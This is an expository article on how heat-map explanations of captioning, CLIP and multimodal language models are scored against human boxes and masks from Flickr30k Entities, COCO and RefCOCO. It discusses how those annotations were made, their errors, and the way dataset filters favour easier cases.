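# Judging visual explanations against human annotations: Flickr30k Entities, COCO and the ground-truth problem

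## What visual explanations are and why they are compared with human annotations

A visual explanation is a picture meant to show which parts of an image a machine-learning model relied on to produce an output, such as a word, a class label or a score. It is usually a heat map, which is a grid of numbers laid over the image, one per pixel or small square patch, where a higher number means more importance. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) name heat maps as the most common kind of explanation that marks regions of the image.

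A model that scores how well photographs match captions gives a high score to a photograph with the caption "a man in an orange hat". To find out which part of the photograph mattered for the word "hat", a researcher runs an explanation method, which returns a heat map with a bright patch near the top of the picture. The photograph comes from a dataset in which people drew boxes around the things the captions mention, so the researcher judges the map by checking whether its brightest point falls inside the box for the hat. It does, and the map counts as a success.

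Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, ran this kind of check on about 8,000 image-caption pairs from Flickr30k and 3,500 from COCO, two widely used collections of captioned photographs. With their method and one of OpenAI's models, the brightest patch fell inside the human-drawn box 72% of the time on Flickr30k and 79% of the time on COCO. The check is quick and reproducible, but it is much less clear what the result implies about the model.

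### Three ways to make a heat map

Some models compute importance weights as part of their normal operation, and researchers can read them off directly. The standard example is the captioning model that Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) built in *Show, Attend and Tell*. It represents an image as a 14 × 14 grid of locations, each with a list of numbers describing that part of the picture. Before writing each word, the model gives every location a positive number called an attention weight, and the 196 weights sum to one. In the simpler of the model's two versions, it then takes the weighted average of the lists and uses it, together with the words so far, to choose the next word. The heat map for that word is made by enlarging the grid of weights to the size of the image and blurring it slightly. Each grid cell draws on a wide area of the image that overlaps heavily with its neighbours' areas,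 so a bright cell does not correspond to one small square of pixels.

Another route goes through gradients. A gradient measures how much an output would change if some number inside the model changed slightly. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), applies this to convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. For an output score $y$, the method averages the gradient over each grid's $Z$ cells to get one weight per grid, then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

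$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Setting negative values to zero keeps only the places that support the output. The score $y$ can be for a class, a word or a whole caption. For one captioned photograph, the map covered the pizza and the man but not a woman standing nearby, whom the caption did not mention.

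The third approach hides parts of the image and records what happens to the output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and noted the classifier's probability for the correct class at every position. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball". RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaces the sliding square with thousands of random masks that each dim a scattered part of the image. If $f(I \odot M_i)$ is the model's score for image $I$ under mask $M_i$, the importance of pixel $p$ is

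$$S(p) \approx \frac{1}{N \cdot \mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(p)$$

In words, a pixel ranks high if the score tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

Methods that hide parts of the image need only the model's inputs and outputs, but they must run the model many times per image. Attention weights and gradients take little compute but require access to the model's internals. Newer methods search for good combinations of regions instead of sampling masks at random. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, report that such searches now lead on tests that remove or restore image regions and track the model's output. This is not too surprising, since the search optimises nearly the same quantity that the tests measure.

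### Captioning models, CLIP and multimodal language models

Three kinds of model recur in this literature, and "the heat map for a word" means something slightly different in each.

A captioning model writes a sentence about an image one word at a time. The attention design of Xu and colleagues produces an attention map over the image for each word, so these models were the natural starting point for comparing maps with what words refer to.

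CLIP models score how well a caption matches an image, rather than generating text. One encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, a separate encoder does the same for the text, and the score comes from multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training on image-caption pairs from the web pushes true pairs towards high scores. Because the model outputs a single number for the whole caption, an ordinary gradient method can show which parts of the image matter for the entire caption, but not for one word such as "hat". To map selected words, Moeller and colleagues split the score into a contribution for every pair of text piece and image patch, then added up the contributions from pairs that involve those words. Contributions can be negative. When the researchers selected one object's name, the region of a different object in the image lowered the score in about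 two thirds of cases.

Multimodal language models, such as LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, take images and text as input and answer in text. Like captioning models, they produce one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Earlier words therefore distort the maps for later ones. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which the map for "fork" also highlights regions that belong to "plate", a word earlier in the same sentence. The paper's method estimates how much of a map comes from earlier words and subtracts it.

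### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be good in two senses. Faithfulness is how well it matches what the model relied on, and plausibility is how well it matches what people expect or find convincing. The usual reference for this distinction is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). The paper is about language models, but it also discusses heat maps, which it treats as true or false claims about which parts of the input mattered more than others to the model's decision.

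An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then produces similar ones for a model's decisions. Its explanations will sound sensible, but nothing ties them to how the model reached those decisions. They warn that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, may be worse off than a judge with no explanation. Because any explanation short of the full model leaves something out, they ask for a measure of how faithful an explanation is, not a yes-or-no test.

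Image researchers had encountered the same distinction earlier. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that a good visual explanation of a class should "localize the target category in the image", meaning that it should show where the object is. They tested separately whether Grad-CAM was faithful. They masked patches of 2,510 images, recorded how the classifier's score changed, and compared the resulting ranking of patches with Grad-CAM's. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Three competing methods scored between 0.168 and 0.220. Grad-CAM scored highest, but it and masking, both reasonable ways to find the important parts of an image, agreed only loosely.

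Li and colleagues score their maps against COCO's object outlines and, unusually, state explicitly that this measures plausibility. They argue that faithfulness tests fail for multimodal language models because hiding part of the image changes the generated text, so the word under study may disappear from the answer. This is a real problem for free-form captions but less of one for short answers. Gu and colleagues test two multimodal language models by keeping the question fixed and tracking the probability of the answer's first token as they mask image regions. They argue that "a plausible heatmap is insufficient" and that only intervening on the image can establish what a model relied on.

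### The box, the map and what the model used

The hat example contains three regions that are easy to confuse.

The *annotated region* is the box that a person drew around the hat. In other datasets it is a mask, an outline that follows the object's edge. The region records where the hat is and does not depend on how any model processes the photograph.

The *used region* is the part of the image that the model actually relied on for "hat". It may be the hat or something that tends to accompany hats, such as a face. Petsiuk and colleagues mention grass as a possible cue for cows and road as a possible cue for cars. The used region may also be only part of the object. In one photograph that Zeiler and Fergus tested, the classifier's output depended most on the wheel of a car.

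The *heat map* is an explanation method's estimate of the image region the model used, and that estimate can be wrong. Moeller and colleagues do not regard their own maps as guaranteed to be faithful.

Faithfulness is how well a heat map matches the region the model used. A localisation score is any measure of agreement between a heat map and an annotated region, and its calculation does not include the region the model used.

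### Why boxes stand in for the used region

Researchers can't compare a heat map directly with the image region the model relied on, because nobody knows which region that is. With an open model, a researcher can print every number in the computation, but every pixel enters that computation and nothing in it marks which pixels the model relied on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, explains that researchers therefore assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that the conclusions can vary from one task or model to the next.

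Asking people to mark the region the model used does not help because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, people who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Hiding parts of the image is a better test, but the result depends on how the researcher hides them. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label an oval region revealed on a blank canvas as a balloon.

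Xu and colleagues judged their attention maps by eye and concluded that the maps "correspond very strongly with human intuition". A year later, in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016) measured the quality of visual attention in deep models, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They used Flickr30k Entities, a then recent addition to Flickr30k that linked noun phrases in the captions to boxes in the images. When they made the model of Xu and colleagues reproduce the human captions, an average of 38% of the attention for a phrase fell inside its box. Attention spread evenly over the whole image would have scored 32%. Readers who had seen only the published examples would probably have expected a wider gap.

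The boxes were also free to use. Liu and colleagues note that collecting links between phrases and regions is expensive, but others had already paid for that work. The main alternative is to ask people about each new set of maps. Selvaraju and colleagues also did this, with 43 crowd workers in one experiment and 54 in another, but such a study must be repeated for each new method. *The XAI alignment problem* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) describes comparison with existing annotations as the more common and convenient option, with the human regions serving as a "substitutive ground truth".

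Boxes are also objective in a limited sense. Annotators drew them before the heat maps existed, without knowing which method the boxes would favour. Two laboratories that apply the same formula to the same map get the same score, so the scores can be used to rank methods. Moeller and colleagues compared five methods on COCO using the same CLIP model, and the share of heat maps with their brightest patch inside the box ranged from 21% to 79%, depending on the method.

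The model was the same in all five cases and relied on the same information. Only the method of drawing the map differed. The method that scored 79% may have recovered more of what CLIP used, or it may just be better at finding the objects that people put boxes around. Every score of this kind raises the question of what agreement with the boxes shows about the model's reasoning.

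## How the Flickr30k Entities annotations were made and what they record

Plummer, Wang and colleagues (2015) collected boxes like the one around the orange hat for *Flickr30k Entities*, to train and test systems on phrase grounding rather than to judge explanations. Phrase grounding is the task of finding the image region that a phrase refers to. They started with Flickr30k, which has 31,783 photographs, mostly of people and animals, and 158,915 captions, five for each photograph. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, linked the phrases in the captions to each other and to places in the photographs. The resulting dataset sorts the phrases into 244,035 groups and has 275,775 boxes, an average of 8.7 per photograph.

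### From five captions to chains of phrases

A program first extracted the noun phrases from each caption. The phrases are short, 2.35 words on average, and never contain one another, so "a man in an orange hat" yields "a man" and "an orange hat". The connecting word "in" is left out, as are personal pronouns such as "she" and "they" and a short list of common words that rarely name anything visible, such as "background" and "air". Nearly every other noun phrase became one of the dataset's 513,644 mentions, which are phrases that may refer to something in the picture.

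The five captions of a photograph tend to name the same things, often in different words. For example, the man's orange hat is "a Blitz hat" in one caption and "a beer can crotched hat" in another. To avoid paying for the same box several times, the researchers had workers group the mentions before anyone drew boxes. A worker saw the photograph and two captions, with one mention from each, and said whether the two mentions refer to the same entity. Mentions that all refer to the same thing, or to the same group of things, form a coreference chain.

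Asking workers to compare every pair of mentions would have cost too much, so they compared each new mention with just one member of each existing chain. This was enough because if "an orange hat" and "a Blitz hat" refer to the same thing, whatever matches one also matches the other. The researchers also assumed that two mentions in the same caption never refer to the same thing. They used word lists to sort mentions into eight types (people, body parts, animals, clothing, instruments, vehicles, scenes and other) and ruled out matches between types.

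Flickr30k Entities measured how much these savings reduced accuracy on 200 images, by collecting several answers for every pair and treating the result as correct. The chosen procedure, which asked more workers when answers contradicted each other, needed about two thirds as many questions as asking about every pair. It matched 96.4% of the correct links but only 86.1% of the correct chains, since a single wrong link can make a whole chain wrong.

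Workers then saw each chain in full and answered whether its mentions all referred to the same set of entities. They approved 90.2% of the 123,758 chains with more than one mention. The researchers split up the rejected chains, keeping together only phrases with the same last word.

This check can catch a phrase that doesn't belong in a chain, but not one that is missing from it. In one photograph a girl jumps onto a yellow circle on the ground, which the captions call "a yellow dot", "a yellow circle", "a splash pad" and "a yellow concrete spot". The annotations split these mentions into three chains, each with a different box.

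### Four tasks for the boxes

Workers drew boxes for whole chains rather than single phrases. In each of four tasks, they saw the photograph and a caption with one mention from the chain highlighted. The researchers always chose the longest mention because they assumed it was the most specific. For the hat, this would be "a beer can crotched hat". All mentions in a chain share its boxes, so anyone who scores a heat map for "an orange hat" may be comparing it with a box that a worker drew after reading a different phrase. This hardly matters for the hat, but it matters more when a chain contains a phrase that doesn't belong there.

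In the first task, Box Requirement, workers decided whether at least one box could be drawn for a mention, the mention referred to a scene or place, or no box was possible. A mention needs no box if it refers to the whole scene ("the park"), to something outside the picture ("the camera" in "pose for the camera") or to an action or abstraction ("a trick"). If one worker thought a box was possible, the mention went on to the drawing task, but two workers had to agree to rule out boxes. Mentions of people, clothing and body parts skipped this task because they so often needed boxes.

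In Box Drawing, a worker either drew one new box around one thing the mention referred to or answered that the mention needed no more boxes. The instructions called for separate boxes around things that were easy to tell apart, so "two people" needed two boxes. For "a crowd of people", a single box around the group was acceptable.

In Box Quality, a worker judged whether the new box fit tightly around the whole of one thing that no other box already covered. If it did not, the box was removed and the chain returned to drawing. In Box Coverage, a worker checked whether the mention had all the boxes it required. If the worker said no, the chain returned to drawing. If the worker said yes, a second worker had to confirm it, and a third broke any tie.

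### A wedding photograph

One photograph in the dataset shows a bride and groom with a wedding cake. Two of its captions mention "a couple", two mention "a bride and groom", and the last begins with "man and woman". The annotations use three chains for these two people, one each for the bride, the groom and the couple. "A couple" cannot belong to the bride's chain because it refers to both people.

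Each chain goes through the box tasks separately. The bride's chain needs one box, the groom's needs one, and the couple's needs two, since the two people are easy to tell apart. That makes four boxes for two people. The researchers removed such duplicates by merging boxes that overlap heavily, which they measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

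$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. The threshold for merging was 0.8, or 0.9 for things of the type "other". After merging, the photograph has one box for the bride and one for the groom, and the couple's chain points to both. The Flickr30k Entities data files list the number of every chain that refers to each box.

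Merging reduced the number of boxes in the dataset by 19.8%. It also reduced the number of chains by 5.9%, because the researchers combined chains that pointed to exactly the same boxes. They never merged clothing with people, so a long dress can have its own box, nearly identical to that of the woman wearing it.

The annotations omit much of what the five captions say about the wedding. In "smile as they view their wedding cake", the word "they" has no chain because it is a pronoun. "Smile", "cutting" and "behind" are not noun phrases, so no worker had to locate them in the picture.

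### How reliable the annotations are

At first the researchers mixed questions with known answers into the work and rejected jobs from workers who got them wrong. This worked well for grouping mentions and deciding whether a box was needed, but in the other three box tasks they had to reject between a third and a half of the jobs. So they switched to a list of trusted workers, who had to do well on 30 test items before getting any real work and stay accurate on occasional tests afterward.

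| Task | Accuracy of trusted workers | Minimum to stay on the list | Rejected jobs among other workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking mentions | 90.6%* | 80% | 2%* |
| Checking chains | 90.6%* | 83% | 2%* |
| Box Requirement | 88.4% | 83% | under 1% |
| Box Drawing | 82.4% | 70% | 38.3% |
| Box Quality | 88.0% | 78% | 52.7% |
| Box Coverage | 89.2% | 80% | 35.4% |

*One figure for both grouping tasks together.

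The 82.4% for drawing is the share of new boxes that passed Box Quality. Chains whose boxes failed went back for another attempt, so the figure does not mean that 17.6% of the boxes in the dataset are wrong. The 88.0% for the workers who approved boxes is probably more informative about the finished boxes, since a single approval was enough to admit one.

Plummer and colleagues estimate that, in the finished dataset, the noun-phrase program made mistakes in under 1% of mentions and that under 1% of chains contain grouping mistakes. Because an average photograph has more than 16 mentions and 7 chains, about 8% of photographs have at least one of these mistakes. This estimate excludes boxes that are too loose or that surround the wrong thing.

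Cervantes (2018), one of the dataset's creators, reported "significant noise" in the annotations in *Entity-Based Scene Understanding* and described a corrected version, Flickr30k Entities v2, for which trained annotators went through about 9,000 of the images by hand. They changed the phrase boundaries in 35% of these images, the links between chains and boxes in 38%, and the grouping of mentions in 90%. A typical grouping mistake put "a dog" into the same chain as "a group of dogs", which linked the single dog to the boxes for all the dogs.

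These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier 8%. About 3,000 of the images came from the training set, and Cervantes had picked them using filters for signs of error. The annotators also had to add the pronouns that were deliberately left out of the original, which may account for part of the 90%. But selection can't explain all the changes to box links. Even if all 3,000 suspicious images needed them, so did about 400 of the other 6,000, and the real number is probably higher.

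In the corrected version, annotators could link existing boxes to other phrases but drew no new ones, so anything without a box in the original still has none. On about 800 images that several of them reviewed, their agreement was 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.68 on a measure that gives no credit for partial matches. Some of the disagreement in the original is therefore likely to come from the task itself, not only from careless crowd workers.

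Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *MDETR*, found errors in a different way, by checking the first 100 validation cases in which their best phrase-grounding model was marked wrong. In more than half, the problem was in the annotation. Some phrases, such as "beach" or "tree", had no clear location. Some members of groups had no box or shared one with a neighbour. Other boxes were too large, cut off part of the object or surrounded the wrong thing.

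They extrapolated to the rest of the dataset and estimated that around 10% of the labels are faulty. This is a rough figure from a small sample, and it may be too low. They looked only at cases where the model and the annotation disagreed, so they would have missed any bad box that the model happened to match.

With an error rate near 10%, some of the heat map misses that Moeller and colleagues counted on Flickr30k may be mistakes in the boxes. A difference of one or two points between explanation methods is also hard to interpret, unless the errors affect both methods equally.

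### What has no box

Most chains (59.1%) have one box, while 20.0% have several and 20.9% have none. Chains about people have 1.95 boxes on average, and chains about scenes have 0.62. The missing boxes are therefore concentrated in scene phrases, which appear in the captions of 79.7% of photographs.

Some phrases have no box even though they refer to something visible. A park may extend across a whole photograph, but a box around the entire picture would be useless for phrase grounding. Plummer and colleagues note that "building" sometimes refers to the whole image and sometimes to an object that fills part of it. They leave phrases without boxes out of their grounding test, so it covers only things that a person can surround with a rectangle. Comparing heat maps with the same boxes has the same limit, so it cannot be used to judge a map for "the park" or "a trick".

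The researchers used word lists to exclude some phrases before workers saw them, which works badly when a phrase's meaning depends on context. Cervantes points out that "the middle" is a visible place in "the middle of the street" but not in "the middle of a jump". Some captions have nothing to do with their photographs. Plummer and colleagues supply a list of these with the data and warn that it is probably incomplete.

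Things that none of the five captions mentions also have no boxes. People describing a photograph seldom list every sleeve and shoe. Plummer and colleagues found this gap so widespread, especially for clothing and body parts, that they dropped average precision. That measure penalises a system for finding extra regions, and many of the extra regions were correct but had no box. The same gap can affect how a heat map is judged. If three men in a photograph wear shirts and the captions mention only one of the shirts, a map for "shirt" could be brightest on another man's shirt, which is outside the box.

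Caption writers' choices about what to mention also slant the dataset strongly towards people and clothing. Captions mention people in 94.2% of the photographs and clothing in 69.9%, but vehicles in 13.8% and animals in 12.0%. Results on Flickr30k Entities are therefore mostly about pictures of people and the things they wear, hold and stand beside. These things are close together or overlap, and 49.2% of the boxes lie completely inside another box, as a hat's box may lie inside its wearer's. This overlap makes it easier for a heat map to score well on the larger thing by highlighting the smaller one.

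When a phrase has several boxes, researchers have to decide what counts as a match. Some replace the boxes with one large box around them all, as Ma (2026) did in *Where Grounding Accuracy Lives on the IoU Curve* for a test on 14,481 phrases. If the phrase refers to two friends at opposite ends of a photograph, the large box mostly covers whatever is between them.

### Reference and evidence

The bride's chain contains "a bride" twice and "woman" once, and all three phrases share one box around the whole person. The box correctly records who the phrases refer to, but different parts of the picture support the words "bride" and "woman". The parts that support "bride" probably include the dress, which is inside the box, and perhaps the wedding cake, which has its own box. If a model relied on the cake to match "a bride" to this photograph, a faithful heat map for the phrase would highlight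 the cake and miss the bride's box.

Kojima, Averbuch-Elor and Artzi (2023), in *A Joint Study of Phrase Grounding and Task Performance*, turned Flickr30k Entities into a game in which a model reads a caption and picks the matching photograph from six similar ones. They also had the model locate each phrase of the caption and compared its answers with the human boxes. Across this game and two other tasks, success at the task did not reliably accompany success at locating the phrases, so a model can evidently reach the right answer without being able to locate the regions that people marked.

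In *Atomic Visual Entailment*, Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026) tried to use the boxes as a record of evidence. Their system classifies a photograph as supporting a sentence, contradicting it, or doing neither, and gives the visible evidence for its answer in a short phrase. For one photograph, the sentence "A skater is being photographed" is false, and the evidence is that the person in mid-air is on a bicycle.

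Vethiappan and colleagues took 5,000 test cases in which a photograph either supports or contradicts a claim, and looked for a Flickr30k Entities annotation that matched each evidence phrase. They found one in 82.1% of cases, with a higher share when the photograph supported the claim (86.9%) than when it contradicted it (77.3%). The remaining phrases described evidence that the captions do not name. The researchers treat their scores as an approximation because the boxes belong to caption phrases and not to evidence.

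The workers who made Flickr30k Entities marked what a phrase refers to, and nobody asked them what in the photograph supports it. Other datasets do ask people for evidence. *Attentive Explanations* (2017) describes two whose annotators saw a photograph with either a question and its answer or the name of an activity, then outlined the regions that "most prominently justify the answer". Even these outlines record what convinces a person, which may not be what a model used.

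## How COCO object labels are linked to words in captions

Flickr30k Entities links each box to a phrase. COCO has object outlines and captions for the same photographs, but doesn't link the outlines to words in the captions. Anyone who wants to check whether a heat map for "dog" falls on the dog must first decide which outline, if any, "dog" refers to. Researchers have matched words to outlines in several ways, and each leaves out different words and objects.

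### What COCO contains

Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) collected 328,000 photographs for *Microsoft COCO*, a dataset for training and testing systems that find and outline objects. They chose 91 classes of everyday object, partly by asking children aged 4 to 8 to name what they saw around them. To get cluttered scenes rather than pictures of single objects, they searched the photo site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car".

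Eight crowd workers per photograph then looked for the classes present, and eight more put a cross on each instance (individual object) of a class. One worker traced each instance's outline by clicking around its edge, and three to five others judged the result. The filled outline is the instance's mask. If a photograph had more than 10 to 15 instances of a class, workers painted the rest as a single "crowd" region. An average photograph has 7.7 instances from 3.5 classes.

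Only 80 of the 91 classes have masks. Lin and colleagues skipped hats, shoes and eyeglasses because there were too many of them, windows and doors because they were hard to label consistently, and plates because workers confused them with bowls. The man's orange hat would therefore have no mask in COCO. The researchers also left out things without clear edges, such as sky and grass, and parts of objects, such as faces and wheels.

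The captions come from a separate project, described in *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015), which asked workers to describe a photograph in a sentence of at least eight words. The instructions included "Describe all the important parts of the scene" and "Do not describe unimportant details." Five people wrote captions for each photograph. Workers nearly always mentioned some things, such as elephants, but mentioned others inconsistently. A photograph can therefore have a mask for a spoon that no caption mentions, or a caption that mentions a hat with no mask.

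### Matching words by similarity

Liu and colleagues needed a region for each noun in COCO's captions so that they could train a captioning model's attention, although they measured attention only on Flickr30k. They used word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from large amounts of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. For a noun $w$ and an object of class $c_j$ with region $R_j$, each point $i$ of the image gets the value

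$$\hat\beta_i = \begin{cases}\text{sim}(w, c_j) & \text{if } i \text{ lies in } R_j \text{ and } \text{sim}(w,c_j) > 1/3\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here, sim is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The researchers then shrank the result to the model's 14 × 14 attention grid and rescaled it to sum to one. For the caption "a boy is playing with a dog", the region for "boy" is on a person and the region for "dog" is on the dog.

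Because every point in a region gets the same value, a large object with a loosely related name can outweigh a small object with the right name. Suppose a word has similarity 1 with a class whose region covers 10 grid cells, and similarity 0.4 with another class whose region covers 40. The totals are 10 and 16, so 62% of the reference lies on the wrong object.

Liu and colleagues show two failures of their method. In "A young girl and a woman preparing food in a kitchen", both "girl" and "woman" match the class person, so both words get the same region, which covers both people. A heat map for "girl" that highlights the woman would therefore fit this reference as well as one that highlights the girl. The adjective "young" gets no region, because the method matches only nouns.

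The word "kitchen" caused a different problem. Its similarity to "spoon" is above the threshold because the two words appear in the same texts, so the method placed the kitchen on objects such as a spoon and an oven. To fix this, the researchers assigned the whole image to any caption word on the list of 40 scene names that Lin and colleagues had used as search terms. This is sensible for training, but any heat map will fall inside a region that covers the whole image. Scene words that are not on the list still go through the similarity match.

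### Borrowing regions from a detector

*Show, Control and Tell* (Cornia, Baraldi and Cucchiara, 2018) introduced COCO Entities, which was built for a captioning system that users steer by choosing image regions. The regions in COCO Entities come from an object detector trained on a different dataset, not from COCO's human-drawn masks. The detector recognises far more kinds of object than COCO's 80, and the test set of COCO Entities includes 730 classes.

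For every noun, Cornia and colleagues listed the five class names whose word vectors were most similar to the noun's. They linked the noun to the most similar class that the detector had found in the photograph, even if it was the fifth on the list. They report that an extensive manual check turned up few false matches. A phrase can be linked to several regions when the detector finds several objects of the class, so the link does not always show which man is "a man in a white t-shirt".

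Some phrases had no match. In the training set, the researchers used the detector's most confident detections instead. In the validation and test sets, they dropped the whole caption, even if its other phrases had matched. The test set ended up with 7,797 captions. Their standard split has 5,000 test photographs with about five captions each, so roughly two thirds of the captions seem to be missing.

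The filter keeps only captions in which a detector could find everything mentioned. Objects that are half hidden, tiny or unusual are hard for a detector and probably also for the model whose heat maps are being tested, so the filter removes many of the cases most likely to expose a failure. Because a detector rather than a person drew the boxes, scoring heat maps against them also compares one model's output with another's.

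### Keeping one object per class

Moeller and colleagues linked caption words to COCO classes with a dictionary of synonyms. Such a dictionary can list "puppy" under dog, but it matches "kitchen" to spoon only if someone adds that entry. The method leaves out words for things outside the 80 classes. It also leaves out colours and other attributes, because the researchers made the heat map only for the words that name the class.

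They kept an object only if it was the only one of its class in the photograph and its box was larger than one patch of the model's grid. On a 14 × 14 grid, a patch is about 0.5% of the image. This left 3,500 image-caption pairs, compared with 8,000 from Flickr30k. COCO produced fewer pairs even though its validation split has at least 5,000 photographs and Flickr30k's test split has only 1,000.

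The one-object rule makes sense because COCO doesn't record which object a caption refers to. If a photograph shows three dogs and the caption says "a dog catches a frisbee", a box around the wrong dog would make a correct heat map look like a failure. But the rule also removes every photograph in which the model has to tell one dog from another, so a method that highlights any dog-like shape will do just as well as one that picks out the right dog. The average photograph has 7.7 instances across 3.5 classes, so the rule excludes a lot.

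### Phrases written to single out an object

Other researchers asked people to write new phrases for COCO's masks. A phrase that picks out one object, such as "giraffe on left", is called a referring expression. The main collections, *RefCOCO*, *RefCOCO+* and *RefCOCOg*, contain more than 360,000 such phrases.

*Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) describes how a two-player game produced RefCOCO and RefCOCO+. One player saw a photograph with an outlined object and wrote a phrase for it. The other player saw only the photograph and the phrase, and had to click on the object. Every photograph contains at least two objects of the same class, so the class name alone is often not enough to identify the object. In RefCOCO+, players could not use location words, so they wrote phrases such as "giraffe with lowered head". About half of the objects are people.

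For RefCOCOg, Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*, had one worker write a description and another click on the object it described. They kept the description if the click landed inside the object's mask. Without the time pressure of a game, workers wrote longer descriptions, averaging 8.4 words compared with about 3.6 in RefCOCO. Mao and colleagues selected only objects that had one to three others of the same class in the photograph and whose boxes filled at least 5% of the image.

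RefCOCOg's conditions are the reverse of the one-object rule used by Moeller and colleagues, so no object can qualify for both tests if both count instances from the same masks. Two papers can therefore both report a localisation score "on COCO" without testing any of the same objects.

Referring expressions bring attributes and relations back into the test, but each mask belongs to a whole phrase rather than a single word. Mao and colleagues reproduce a RefCOCO example in which an annotator wrote "Orange shirt" to identify a goalkeeper. COCO has no shirt class, so the mask covers the goalkeeper from head to foot. A heat map bright only on the shirt would lie inside the mask but cover little of it, and one bright on the goalkeeper's shoes would count as a hit.

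Some phrases also depend on things outside the mask. Identifying "the second man from the left" requires looking at the first man, who is not part of the annotated region. People also wrote these phrases to help someone find an object, whereas captions are meant to describe a scene.

Later datasets fill some of the gaps. *AMLRIS* (2026) describes gRefCOCO, which has 80,022 phrases that refer to several objects and 32,202 that refer to nothing in the photograph. *Towards Unified Referring Expression Segmentation Across Omni-Level Visual Target Granularities* (2025) adds 26,000 masks for parts of objects, with 70,000 phrases. *SaFiRe* (2025) introduces a test set of longer phrases, averaging 12.6 words. Its examples have distracting objects in the photograph or a target whose class the phrase doesn't name.

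### How the filters favour easier cases

The four approaches treat difficult words and objects differently:

| Reference | Words outside the 80 classes | Attributes | Several instances of a class | Small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Dropped, or matched to a related class | Ignored | All marked together | Kept |
| Cornia and colleagues | Kept if the detector finds a match | Ignored in matching | Can be marked together | Kept if detected |
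| Moeller and colleagues | Dropped | Ignored | Dropped | Dropped up to one patch |
| RefCOCO family | Never the target | Kept | One singled out | Mostly dropped |

Object size directly affects scores. Liu and colleagues found that in Flickr30k, attention spread evenly over the image puts 12% of its weight inside small boxes and 74% inside large ones. Removing small objects therefore raises the average score of any method, including one that ignores the model. The one-patch limit is mild, and much less strict than the 5% limit in RefCOCOg.

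RefCOCO itself also contains few small objects. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models* that the smallest object in RefCOCO's validation and test sets has a box with the area of a 105 × 105 pixel square. COCO researchers usually call an object small if it is under 32 × 32 pixels.

Filters also change the mix of classes, so an overall average depends on how many images of each class pass the filter, as well as on the heat maps. Scores can differ widely between classes. For one CLIP model, Moeller and colleagues found an average of 92% of the positive heat inside the box for sheep and 7% for snowboards. The one-object rule probably widens this gap, because a photograph with a single sheep is likely to be a close-up, while a single snowboard is usually a thin strip under somebody's feet.

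As in Flickr30k Entities, the test is also limited to objects that caption writers chose to mention. A high score on COCO is best read as a score on prominent objects with common names.

### Errors in the masks and phrases

All of these references except COCO Entities take COCO's masks, or boxes drawn around them, as correct. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, inspected thousands of masks and found several recurring faults:

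- Outlines are coarse, because workers clicked points and the software joined them with straight lines.
- Masks have no holes, so the mask of a pair of scissors covers the gaps in its handles.
- Some masks include whatever lies in front of the object and others go around it.
- Some objects have no mask, and some masks cover several objects at once.
- In the validation set, 410 pairs of masks overlap almost completely, often because workers labelled one object twice, such as an armchair as both a chair and a couch.

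COCO-ReM is a corrected version of COCO, made with the help of a segmentation model and a more complete set of masks for the same photographs. Its validation set was checked by hand and has 40,689 instances instead of 36,781.

Singh and colleagues then scored fifty object detectors on both versions, and many pairs swapped ranks. For instance, ViTDet scored higher than Mask2Former, whose outlines are visibly sharper, on the original masks but lower on the corrected ones. Nearly all the change came from strict scoring. When a predicted mask needed an IoU of only 0.5 with the human mask to count as correct, four leading detectors scored about the same on both versions.

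These rankings are of detectors, but sharper masks are unlikely to change the ranking of explanation methods much, because most heat maps are too coarse for slightly better outlines to matter.

 

Missing and merged masks are a more serious problem, particularly for the one-object rule. If workers outlined only one of three apples, or drew a single mask around a bunch of bananas, the photograph appears to contain one instance and passes the filter. A heat map that is brightest on an unmarked apple then counts as a miss. Inconsistent masks can also turn misses into hits. If a dining table's mask includes the dishes on it, a heat map for "table" can count as a hit when it highlights a plate.

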